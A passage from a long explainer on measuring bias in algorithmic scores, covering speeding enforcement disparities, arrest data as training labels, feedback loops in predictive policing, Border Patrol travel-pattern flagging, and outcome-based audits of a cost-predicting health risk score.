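Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Speeding is one of the few offences that a machine can measure directly, whether or not an officer is present. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) compares how much people speed in each police beat (the area that a patrol covers) with records of nearly 800,000 police stops for speeding. The speeding data came from a company that tracks driving through phones, and covered about 25 million trips by 270,000 drivers in ten American cities in 2019 and early 2020. The company used phone locations to calculate the share of driving time in each beat that people spent at least 15 kilometres per hour over the limit.

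Speeding in a police beat was almost uncorrelated with the share of non-white residents (0.04). But after adjusting for driving time and speeding, Cai and colleagues estimated that a beat with 75 percent non-white residents had about 20 percent more police stops than one with 25 percent, on average across the ten cities.

The results vary widely between cities. The same comparison, calculated from their estimates for each city, gives nearly three times as many stops in Mesa, Arizona, and about 45 percent fewer in Houston, where police enforced the limit more heavily in white neighbourhoods. (The Houston result disappeared under a different statistical model.) One reason is that police concentrated on a few places. In every city, areas with 10 percent of the population accounted for more than half of speeding stops, so a commander's choice of a few roads could determine which group police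 stopped more. At least on the main model, Houston's traffic records did not exaggerate offending by non-white drivers, so an analyst can't assume that such records always do.

Drivers whom a company tracks by phone may be more careful than others, and at least some of the police records are several years older than the driving data. The researchers reweighted drivers to match where people live and repeated the analysis with data from another company, TomTom. The results were similar, with a somewhat larger average disparity. The researchers could not see the race of individual drivers, so they compared neighbourhoods.

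*High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) follows 222,838 rideshare drivers in Florida and estimates that minority drivers were 24 to 33 percent more likely than white drivers to get a speeding citation when travelling at the same speed. *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (2024) finds that in Chicago, tickets from automatic cameras matched the racial mix of drivers better than police stops did. On streets where half of the drivers were Black, about 70 percent of police stops involved Black drivers.

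### The case for using arrests for violent crime

None of this evidence concerns robbery or assault, and people who defend arrest data can accept all of it. They argue that analysts should use arrests for violent crime and avoid drug and traffic arrests. Victims bring most violent crimes to police attention, so patrol patterns matter less, and officers have less freedom to ignore such serious offences.

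The national victim survey, which includes crimes that nobody reported to police, also provides an independent check. For the violent offences that both the survey and arrest statistics cover, the offenders victims describe have roughly the same racial makeup as the people police arrest. By the benchmark formula, that means Black and white offenders have similar detection rates on average. Victims have no stake in justifying police decisions, and most violent crime is between people of the same race, so prejudice against another group is unlikely to explain the match.

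Studies of crimes known to police also support the argument. Several found that police were less likely to arrest Black offenders than white ones, the opposite of what critics of arrest data would expect. If anything, a score trained on violent arrests should therefore understate the risk posed by Black offenders. Researchers who validate risk scores, including Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp, have used violent arrests for such reasons, and Fogliato and colleagues quote a description of these arrests as "the most unbiased criterion" available.

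This is a good argument for preferring violent arrests to drug arrests, but a much weaker one for treating violent arrests as a measure of violence, because it concerns only averages for large groups. A risk score distinguishes between individuals, and two groups can have the same average detection rate even if rates vary widely within each group.

### Testing the case with incident data

To look for that variation, Fogliato and colleagues selected about 3.5 million NIBRS incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. Because the offender's race comes from the incident report, the researchers could compare people police arrested with people police did not arrest.

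| Offence | Incidents | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57 percent | 43 percent |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62 percent | 44 percent |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27 percent | 25 percent |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36 percent | 19 percent |
| Murder | 9,181 | 73 percent | 67 percent |

Police arrested white offenders more often for every offence, with large gaps for assault and robbery. This confirms the earlier studies that people rely on when they defend arrests for violent crime as a measure of offending, but the geography of the arrests supports the critics of that measure.

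Memphis's low arrest rate for simple assault pulled down Tennessee's statewide arrest rate for Black offenders. The city accounted for 51 percent of the state's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5 percent of those by white offenders. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 percent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54 percent led to an arrest, and 57 percent of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Detroit likewise pulled down Michigan's arrest rate for Black offenders. It accounted for 36 percent of incidents with Black offenders and 2 percent of those with white offenders, and its arrest rate was 20 percent, compared with 43 percent in the rest of the state.

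Much of the racial gap thus comes from differences between places. The gap was smaller within states, averaging 6 percentage points for simple assault. Some of it remained within individual police agencies, and in South Carolina it did not come from differences between cities and their surroundings. In most states, agencies with a larger share of Black offenders tended to make arrests in a smaller share of cases.

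The researchers also tried to isolate the effect of race with a statistical model that adjusted for the victim, the weapon, the location and other circumstances. White offenders still had slightly higher odds of arrest for assault and about 27 percent higher odds for robbery, but there was no clear difference for rape or murder. These results changed when the researchers gave more weight to different kinds of incident. Offenders' race mattered more when the victim was white, and the estimate shrank or even reversed when the victim was Black. A single number for the effect of race on arrest, as many earlier studies reported, therefore depends on which crimes and places are in the data.

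Fogliato and colleagues discuss two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with more Black offenders. Police may put less effort into solving crimes with Black victims, especially less serious crimes. Or residents may be less willing to identify suspects because they distrust the police, often after years of heavy street enforcement. If the second explanation is right, aggressive policing of minor offences could raise the detection rate for drugs and lower it for violence in the same neighbourhood. NIBRS has too little information on cooperation to distinguish between the two explanations.

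### What incident data leave out

Some of the variation between cities may come from how agencies keep records. If an agency doesn't report cases that ended without an arrest, its arrest rate will look too high. NIBRS also omits complaints that police dismissed as "unfounded", and most Hispanic people appear in the data as white. The 16 states are not representative of the country, and excluding crimes with several offenders or victims removes many incidents.

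Unreported crime is a bigger problem because it affects how to interpret the racial gap. The arrest rates in the table cover only crimes that police know about, and Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that people are generally more likely to report crimes with Black victims. Since most violence is within racial groups, this would raise the detection rate for Black offenders and offset their lower arrest rate. For example, if victims of Black offenders reported 52 percent of simple assaults and victims of white offenders reported 40 percent, multiplying by the arrest rates of 43 and 57 percent would give nearly equal detection rates of 22.4 and 22.8 percent.

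Those reporting rates are invented, but the calculation shows how victim surveys and incident data could both be right. Surveys allow arrests to be compared with all offences, including those never reported to police, while incident data cover only offences known to police. An auditor who used only NIBRS would find a large bias against white offenders when there was almost none between offence and arrest, and correcting scores for that apparent bias would create a new one.

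Victim surveys can't settle the matter alone, either. They provide little information about how detection varies between Memphis and Nashville, or between people who attack strangers and people who attack a partner. They also can't cover murder or offences without a victim. They support using violent arrests to compare racial averages, but they don't measure most of the variation that matters to an individual's score.

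### From arrest records to scores

Errors in arrest records can affect a risk score through its training labels, when analysts train it to predict re-arrest, and through its inputs, when it counts past arrests. Neil and Zanger-Tishler describe several ways racial differences in arrest could bias scores, but they found that little research has tried to measure that bias. This section therefore mostly describes possible effects, and their size in tools now in use is largely unknown.

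The Tennessee figures show how adjusting a risk score to match local arrest records could make it less accurate as a measure of offending. Suppose that analysts train one score on equal numbers of people released in Memphis and Nashville, that the score has no information about the city, and that 40 percent of each group commit one simple assault that police learn about. At the arrest rates above, 10.4 percent of the Memphis group and 21.6 percent of the Nashville group will have a new arrest. The score will give everyone the average, 16 percent. An auditor in Memphis will find that it overestimates re-arrest and may recommend lowering it, even though it is already far below the 40 percent who commit an assault.

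A check by race would be just as misleading. If the two groups have the same racial makeup as the offenders in each city's data, 14.8 percent of Black people and 19.3 percent of white people will have a new arrest. The score will appear biased against Black people, and adjusting it to match each race's re-arrest rate would give white people higher scores than Black people who reoffend at the same rate. Fogliato and colleagues warn of this danger in correcting a score using only re-arrest data.

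For heroin in Seattle, the error would run the other way. A score trained on arrests for heroin delivery would exaggerate the risk for Black suppliers relative to white ones. Many tools predict an arrest for any offence, which combines drug arrests with arrests for assault, and the errors may partly cancel out or one may dominate. The answer depends on how many arrests of each kind police make, which a department can change by starting a drug operation. (If a score also steers patrols, its own output can change the mix.)

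Counts of past arrests have the same problems, and they also greatly understate how much crime some frequent offenders commit. These people commit more than 100 crimes a year and have a low chance of arrest for each one. They are still more likely than occasional offenders to have a record at all.

Repeated offending also complicates any attempt to correct the labels, because the bias in a re-arrest label depends on how often people offend as well as on how often police catch them. Suppose police detect each offence with probability p, independently of the others. Someone who commits n offences during the follow-up period then has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of at least one arrest. If p is 20 percent in one neighbourhood and 10 percent in another, people who offend once are twice as likely to have a new arrest in the first neighbourhood. For people who offend five times, the chances are 67 and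 41 percent, and for people who offend 20 times, 99 and 88 percent.

NIBRS cannot supply those frequencies because it does not track offenders across incidents. Studies that ask people about their own offending can, but they mostly cover young people in a few places. One long-running project, for example, studied adolescents in Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) instead estimate the number of unobserved offences to calculate how much those offences could distort a score.

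## When the score directs the enforcement that produces its next labels

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur. It ranks districts by their recorded incidents, and commanders send more patrols to the districts at the top. Officers find offences where they patrol, the department adds those offences to its database, and the software uses them to compute the next ranking. This feedback loop can make the records misleading even if they were accurate at first.

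The loop's strength depends on how incidents reach the database. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) calls an incident "discovered" if an officer on patrol finds it and "reported" if a resident tells the police. Only discovered incidents depend directly on where commanders send patrols.

### Two districts with nearly equal crime

Suppose a department has 1,000 patrols a month for two districts. A patrol has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in district A and an 11 percent chance in district B. The department splits its patrols equally in the first month, and after that in proportion to the incidents that officers discovered the month before. Leaving out chance variation, this is what happens:

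| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Incidents found in A | Incidents found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 6 | 383 | 617 | 38 | 68 |
| 12 | 260 | 740 | 26 | 81 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |

By month 25 the database shows about eleven times as much crime in B as in A, although the true rate is only a tenth higher. B gets 91 percent of patrols. It would get 52 percent if each district's share of patrols matched its share of actual crime, the goal Ensign and colleagues adopt.

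The mistake in this example is to use the number of incidents found as a measure of crime, when that number is the crime rate multiplied by the number of patrols. B's small lead in the first month brings it more patrols, which find more incidents, and the ratio between the districts grows by 10 percent every month. This happens even though no officer has treated anyone unfairly or overlooked anything.

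Chance can also determine which district gets more patrols. With 500 patrols in each district in the first month, officers would find more crime in A, the safer district, than in B roughly three times in ten. The department would then send most of the next month's patrols to A.

### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues analyse the loop using an urn model from probability theory. Each ball represents a recorded incident, red for district A and black for district B. Every day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

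When both districts have the same crime rate, the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. The two Oakland neighbourhoods with the most records had 609 and 379 past drug incidents. If the urn starts with those numbers of red and black balls, the red share will stay close to 62 percent however long the patrols continue. The process does not correct the share toward 50 percent, even though the crime rates are equal, so whatever produced the original imbalance, including past enforcement, keeps determining where police look.

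When the rates differ, let n_A and n_B be the current numbers of balls and λ_A and λ_B the chances of finding a crime on a visit. The next ball added will be for B with probability

n_B λ_B / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B).

If λ_B is larger than λ_A, this is always greater than B's current share of the balls. Ensign and colleagues use an earlier theorem about urns to prove that B's share eventually reaches 100 percent, even if the rates are 10 and 11 percent.

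The theorem's long-run result can take a very long time to appear. In an urn that starts with equal numbers and keeps every ball, the average trend implies that A's records would have to grow to about 3.5 billion times their starting number before B's share reached 90 percent. For districts this similar, the starting counts and early luck matter much more than the theorem does. Dropping old records makes the shift much faster, which is why the department in the table, with its one-month memory, reaches 91 percent in about two years.

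Larger differences in crime also speed it up. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland neighbourhoods using estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug-use incidents a day, and gave each ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing after every round. The first neighbourhood should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days its share converged to 100 percent.

### Discounting incidents by the chance of having looked

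The proposed correction is to discard some of the records. If police go to one district 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, the department drops 90 percent of the incidents they discover in the first and 10 percent of those they discover in the second. In the urn model, an officer who finds a crime draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the two draws have different colours. If x is B's share of the balls, the chance of adding a ball for B is x λ_B (1 − x), and for A it is (1 − x) λ_A x. Both contain the factor x(1 − x), so the urn gains balls in proportion to the true crime rates.

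In month 12 of the table, B got 74 percent of the patrols, so the department would keep 26 percent of B's 81 incidents, or about 21, and 74 percent of A's 26, or about 19. That restores the true ratio of 1.1 to 1. The department could instead keep every incident and weight each one by the inverse of the chance that police were there, which has the same effect. Survey statisticians use such weights when some people are more likely than others to end up in a sample.

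Because the correction changes only the inputs, a department could apply it to commercial software without seeing the code. Ensign and colleagues tried it on the algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest vendors, in simulations lasting a year. Without the correction, the share of patrols going to each neighbourhood varied widely from run to run. The corrected share still fluctuated a lot, but around the right value.

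The correction works only if every district gets some patrols, because no weight can recover incidents from a place where police never go. Sending some patrols at random would guarantee that coverage. The correction also assumes that patrols find crime at the true rate wherever they go. If officers in B notice twice the share of offences that officers in A do, the corrected score will still rate B twice as high as it should.

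In the urn model, a moderate supply of residents' reports weakens the feedback loop enough to turn a total concentration of patrols into a fairly small error. If reported incidents count for half the weight and arrive in proportion to true crime, district B gets 53.6 percent of patrols in the long run instead of the correct 52.4 percent. The first of the two Oakland neighbourhoods would get about 60 percent instead of 56.7. Ensign and colleagues emphasise that the error remains, and their simulations of PredPol's algorithm still seemed prone to runaway feedback with many reported incidents.

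### Drug records in Oakland

The Oakland data came from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which studied what predictive software would do with real police records. Lum and Isaac compared drug incidents recorded by the Oakland police with an estimate of where drug users lived. They made the estimate by combining a synthetic population, built to match the city's demographics, with answers to the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health.

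Drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, apart from differences in population density. But police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, as in other places.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on the records. It adapts a model of earthquakes and aftershocks, in which each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate nearby. In the version that Ensign and colleagues describe, the predicted rate for an area at time t is

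λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is the area's background rate, the tᵢ are the times of past recorded incidents, θ is the size of the aftershock effect and ω is how fast it fades. The inputs include nothing about race or income. Even so, for 2011 the algorithm would have subjected Black residents to targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same for all of them.

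That result involved no feedback, because the records did not change in response to the patrols. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac added 20 percent to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police and fed the extra incidents back into the algorithm. The gap between the predicted crime rates for targeted and untargeted areas widened over the year.

The comparison with drug use is imperfect because it applies national survey answers to one city and places each user's offences at home. The marijuana research described earlier found that racial gaps in arrests shrink when arrests are compared with public purchases, and some of the Oakland gap could have a similar explanation. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where the study originated, responds to critics in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65 percent of the incidents were for possession and that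 most drug use happens indoors. It adds that the feedback simulation doesn't depend on where the users live. This is right, but the simulation does depend on the 20 percent that Lum and Isaac assumed. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that later analysed PredPol's output, also pointed out that the study used no predictions the company had made for a police department.

### The developers' reply

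PredPol objected mainly that it does not predict drug crime. The company told Mic that drug offences "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers" (*(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). It has also said it uses no arrest data. The makers of HunchLab, a competing product, similarly said they predicted property and violent crimes from victims' reports. A burglary victim calls the police whether or not a patrol car is nearby, so sending more patrols should add few burglaries to the database.

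This is a strong reply to the claim of runaway feedback. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites figures in which around 80 percent of crime reports come from victims and witnesses and about 6 percent from police at the scene. If discovered incidents are weighted at only 6 percent in the urn, district B ends up with 52.5 percent of patrols, almost exactly what it should get.

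Developers also argue that patrols deter crime and so reduce incidents in targeted areas. The evidence for deterrence is mixed. A randomized trial in Pittsburgh reported that serious violent crime fell by 34 percent in temporary hot spots, while one in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence of a reduction. Police in the Pittsburgh trial made only four arrests during 20,000 hot spot patrols, so patrols like those would feed almost nothing back into a database of arrests.

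### Victim reports in Bogotá

Using victims' reports does not solve the problem if victims in some places report less. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested this with a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. Across the city's 19 districts, the share of people who had been victims of a crime over half a year ranged from 5 to 18 percent, and the share of victims who told the police ranged from 13 to 33 percent.

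The researchers simulated six years of crime to match the survey, then deleted the unreported crimes. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of the remaining crimes and used it each day for 189 days to select the 50 square kilometres with the highest predicted crime. They repeated this 50 times and compared the selected areas with the true hot spots, which they knew because they had simulated the crimes.

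| District | Victims in half a year | Share who reported | Predicted hot spots as a share of true ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18 percent | 13 percent | 20 percent |
| Kennedy | 13 percent | 28 percent | 126 percent |

Usaquén had the highest victimization rate in the city, but the model assigned it only a fifth of the hot spots it should have had. An area in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another low-reporting district, had to have 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy before the model would select it. A simpler model that averaged each area's past crime counts gave similar results.

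Dividing each district's predicted crime by its reporting rate, which few police departments know, brought the number of hot spots closer to the true number. But it often failed to identify the right places within a district, because it raises every prediction there by the same factor and cannot show where the missing crimes occurred. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that a full correction would take separate surveys in hundreds of small areas. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a cheaper check that compares each region's records with those of similar regions and flags regions whose records look unusual. An auditor can use it to decide where to investigate, but not to estimate how much crime is missing.

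In the Bogotá simulation, patrols did not affect crime or reporting, so the bias comes entirely from the original records and does not grow. This kind of bias remains after developers exclude arrest data. It can also leave victims in low-reporting districts with too little protection. It does not always favour the same groups. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which assaults with a Black offender and a Black victim had the highest reporting rate of any racial combination. Software trained on victims' reports could therefore send too many patrols to some Black neighbourhoods for reasons unrelated to police prejudice.

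### The Los Angeles field trial

Field trials can show how officers behave when they receive a forecast, which simulations cannot. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared the earthquake-style forecasts with hot spots chosen by crime analysts in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department and two of the Kent Police in England. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) examined arrests from the Los Angeles trial and found no significant difference in their racial make-up between the two methods. Officers made more arrests at the places the software chose, but the number was similar or lower after adjusting for the crime rate there.

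This is evidence that switching from analysts to software did not make arrests much more racially skewed during the trial, but it doesn't show that either method was unbiased. Analysts often work from the same police records as software. If those records overstate crime in some neighbourhoods, both methods will send too many patrols there and the comparison will show no difference. Adjusting for the crime rate has the same weakness if the rate comes from police records, because inflated records would make a high number of arrests look normal.

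The methods could also have differed by too little for the trial to detect. If each method had produced 500 arrests, for example, and half of the people arrested belonged to one group, that group's share would have had to differ by about 6 percentage points between the methods to be statistically significant. The trial also provides little evidence about slow feedback, which would appear as changes in the records and forecasts over several years. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a review by the R Street Institute, a think tank, reports that several researchers behind the original trial held a financial stake in PredPol.

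### Systems in use in 2025 and 2026

Most of this research concerns software that ranks places, but the most detailed recent reporting is about a federal system that flags vehicles. In *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, an Associated Press investigation, Tau and Burke (2025) found that the US Border Patrol uses a network of cameras to read licence plates and an algorithm to pick out drivers whose routes look suspicious. Agents may then ask local police to stop the car, and officers typically give another reason for the stop, such as speeding. Some cameras are far from the border, including one in the Phoenix area more than 120 miles from Mexico.

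Tau and Burke drew on interviews with eight former officials and thousands of pages of documents. In a budget request for 2024, the Border Patrol's parent agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), described a system that helps in "identifying travel patterns indicative of illegal border related activities". The reporters could not find out how the algorithm defines an odd route. CBP told them that law and a strict policy framework govern its use of plate readers but declined to give operational details.

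A second report, Cox's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (2026), identified Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, which look at people's finances, in two Border Patrol sectors. One team prompted a traffic stop in Montana in May 2026, for which the officer gave an obstructed licence plate as the reason. The evidence includes a government document that the agent involved wrote and that was disclosed in the driver's criminal case. It describes the agent reviewing databases, so the targeting may have relied on human judgement rather than a computed score. According to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*, CBP has 20 sectors and declined to say whether other teams exist.

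Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses scores to inform decisions about releasing people from detention or monitoring them electronically. Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security*, based on the department's inventory of its AI systems, lists a "Hurricane Score" and a "Risk Classification Assessment" among the tools used for this. If ICE trained such a score on violations found through closer monitoring, it would create the same loop as patrols do.

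Tau and Burke do not report whether search results are fed back into the Border Patrol's algorithm. If they are, the agency will learn mainly about the kinds of driver it already stops. Accounts of the success rate also differ. A former agent in California put it at 85 percent once he had learned which patterns to look for, while a former official from another sector knew of no successful seizure based on travel patterns alone. A Texas deputy who had searched a flagged driver's car and found nothing said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens".

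To judge whether the algorithm works, an auditor would also need to know how often officers would find contraband in cars it had not flagged, which even an accurate success rate would not show. Tau and Burke mention no outside audit of the system. OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025) reports that after their investigation appeared, Senator Edward Markey wrote to CBP asking for details of the plate readers and their use.

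## Comparing people with the same score on a better outcome

An auditor of the Border Patrol's algorithm would struggle to find any measure of smuggling that did not come from the agency's own searches. Hospitals are easier to audit. Many score patients by predicted cost, but they also keep diagnoses, blood pressure readings and laboratory results, which are better evidence of who is ill. An outcome-based audit uses records like these to check whether people with the same score have the same need.

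### The procedure

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for hospitals, insurers and regulators, set out a version of this audit. It has five steps:

1. State the purpose of the score by finding out which decision it informs.
2. Find an outcome closer to that purpose than the one the model predicts.
3. Sort people into narrow groups by score, such as percentiles.
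4. Within each group, compare the average of the better outcome between the populations of interest.
5. Repeat the comparison with the proxy, to locate the cause of any gap.

The first step can take some investigation. In the guide's worked example, the head of the team using a score can say only that it predicts "risk", and the auditor has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that it predicts next year's medical costs. The purpose can also differ from the proxy in small ways. A clinic may want to know which patients will choose to skip an appointment but have a score that counts every absence, whatever the reason, as court records of missed hearings do.

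For Black and white patients, the test in the fourth step is

E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B],

where R is the score, Y is the better outcome, and W and B are the two groups. The equation holds if white and Black patients with the same score have the same average outcome. This is calibration compared across groups, with a better outcome in place of the proxy.

The fifth step matters because a score can fail the test for reasons other than its label, such as a training sample with too few Black patients. The two comparisons together narrow down the cause:

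| Proxy at equal scores | Better outcome at equal scores | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | No sign of a gap on these outcomes |
| Equal | Unequal | The proxy differs from the target by group |
| Unequal | Unequal | The model predicts badly for one group, and the proxy may also be at fault |
| Unequal | Equal | Errors in the model and the proxy happen to cancel out |

A score can pass the test without being useful. For example, randomly assigned scores would pass if two groups were equally ill on average.

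### A health score that predicted cost

The best-known audit of this kind, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined a commercial score that health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes offer people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments, but places are scarce because they are expensive. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

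The researchers used data from a large academic hospital on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm scored each patient from a year of insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

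The score was meant to find people with complex health needs, so the researchers used the number of active chronic conditions in the following year as their main measure of need. They then repeated the comparison with cost, which the algorithm was built to predict.

| Score | Outcome in the following year | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97th percentile | Active chronic conditions | 4.8 | 3.8 |
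| Median | Medical costs | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Top 5 percent | Medical costs | $35,541 | $34,059 |

At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. Black patients' costs were about the same or slightly higher, so an auditor who looked only at costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate from earlier medical research that the blood pressure difference implies 7.6 percent higher mortality and the HbA1c difference implies 30 percent higher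 mortality.

This is because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year on average. Black patients also had fewer specialist visits and operations, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers consider other possible causes, such as difficulties with transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and the way doctors treat Black patients. They cannot separate these causes with their data, but the audit does not depend on which is right.

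Counting who was selected would also have been misleading. Black patients got fewer places than their illness warranted, even though they made up 17.7 percent of the group above the 97th percentile and only 11.9 percent of the sample. Anyone comparing just those two figures could have concluded that the score favoured Black patients.

To estimate how many fewer Black patients qualified because of the gap, the researchers simulated a programme without it. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the threshold rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

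That figure appears in the paper's abstract as the result of "remedying this disparity", but a new score probably wouldn't reach it. The simulation used illness in the year after the score, which a hospital can't know when it chooses patients. It also depends on the number of chronic conditions being the right measure of need. The figure is best read as an estimate of how unequal the selected group was by that measure.

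### Swapping the label

A more practical test is to retrain the model on a different label. Obermeyer and colleagues built three models with the same method and the same kinds of input, again excluding race. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. They trained each model on two thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table shows the share of each outcome accounted for by the patients each model ranked at or above the 97th percentile.

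| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5 percent | 18.7 percent | 10.5 percent | 14.1 percent |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2 percent | 21.5 percent | 13.0 percent | 21.0 percent |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1 percent | 18.2 percent | 14.8 percent | 26.7 percent |

The researchers describe the models' performance as "notably similar", since the columns for costs and illness vary by only three or four percentage points, whereas the Black share almost doubles. This is broadly fair, but the differences are not trivial. If a hospital switched from predicting total cost to predicting chronic conditions, its top group would account for about a quarter less of future spending and about 40 percent more of the chronic illness. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on the programme's purpose.

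Saving money was part of the algorithm's purpose, so predicting cost was a defensible choice. It was also standard practice. The Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. But care management programmes mainly prevent sudden crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost therefore seems a better label than total cost, even for an administrator who cares only about money. Predicting avoidable cost would have raised the Black share of the top group by half.

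The experiment also confirms the audit's diagnosis, because changing only the label changed who was selected. In the version of these data that the researchers released, removing predictors also improved selection, as the kitchen-sink research described earlier found, but changing the label addresses the cause more directly.

### The manufacturer's response and later practice

Obermeyer and colleagues sent their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

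The replication addresses the concern that one hospital's patients might be unusual. The 84 percent figure is weaker evidence of what would happen in practice, because it comes from an experiment on the company's data. When the paper appeared, the researchers were working with the company without pay and hoped to include improvements in a future version.

The company's public statements were less conciliatory. News reports identified the product as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive on the day the study was published. The company replied that the researchers had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", Government Technology reported. Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* reports that Optum called the study's conclusions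 "misleading" because, it said, health systems use much more than cost to select patients.

The audit confirmed the statement about cost. The point about other information is a better defence, because a biased score might do little harm if doctors corrected for it. The study has some evidence on whether they did, but it gives Optum's defence little support.

The consulting firm Milliman (2020) applied the study's definition of bias to two of its own diagnosis-based models for Medicare patients and reported no sign of racial bias. This was not an independent audit. In general, an audit that checks a diagnosis-based score against diagnoses could miss the same undiagnosed patients that the score misses.

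The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) draws on work with dozens of organisations. It reports that the original finding was replicated elsewhere, that biased algorithms were in use throughout the health system, and that a poorly chosen label caused bias far more often than unrepresentative data did. The organisations were partners rather than a random sample, and the guide does not give the number of scores that passed or failed. KFF Health News' *Senators Weigh Whether Health Care AI Needs a Leash* reports that the 2019 results were still prompting calls for regulation in the US Senate in February 2024.

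### Is the better outcome good enough?

The audit uses recorded illness instead of cost, but recorded illness has some of the same faults, because a patient has to see a doctor to be diagnosed. In the hospital's data, Black patients had fewer outpatient visits per year than white patients (4.31 compared with 4.94), although they were sicker. If more of their conditions went undiagnosed as a result, the true gap in illness at equal scores was larger than the one condition recorded.

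Laboratory results don't depend on a doctor's diagnosis, but they exist only for people who were tested. This could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. If doctors tested Black patients only when they were visibly ill, the tested patients would look sicker than Black patients as a whole. The guide acknowledges that both kinds of measure cover only patients who "show up", and recommends using as many different measures as possible. The finding is convincing largely because diagnoses and test results have different weaknesses but agree.

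Counting conditions is also crude, because a mild thyroid problem counts as much as heart failure. When the researchers compared patients with the same specific illnesses instead of the same number of illnesses, the difference in annual cost shrank from $1,801 to $1,144, so the mix of illnesses explained about a third of the original difference. The rest is still large, and the laboratory results suggest that Black patients' illnesses were, if anything, more severe.

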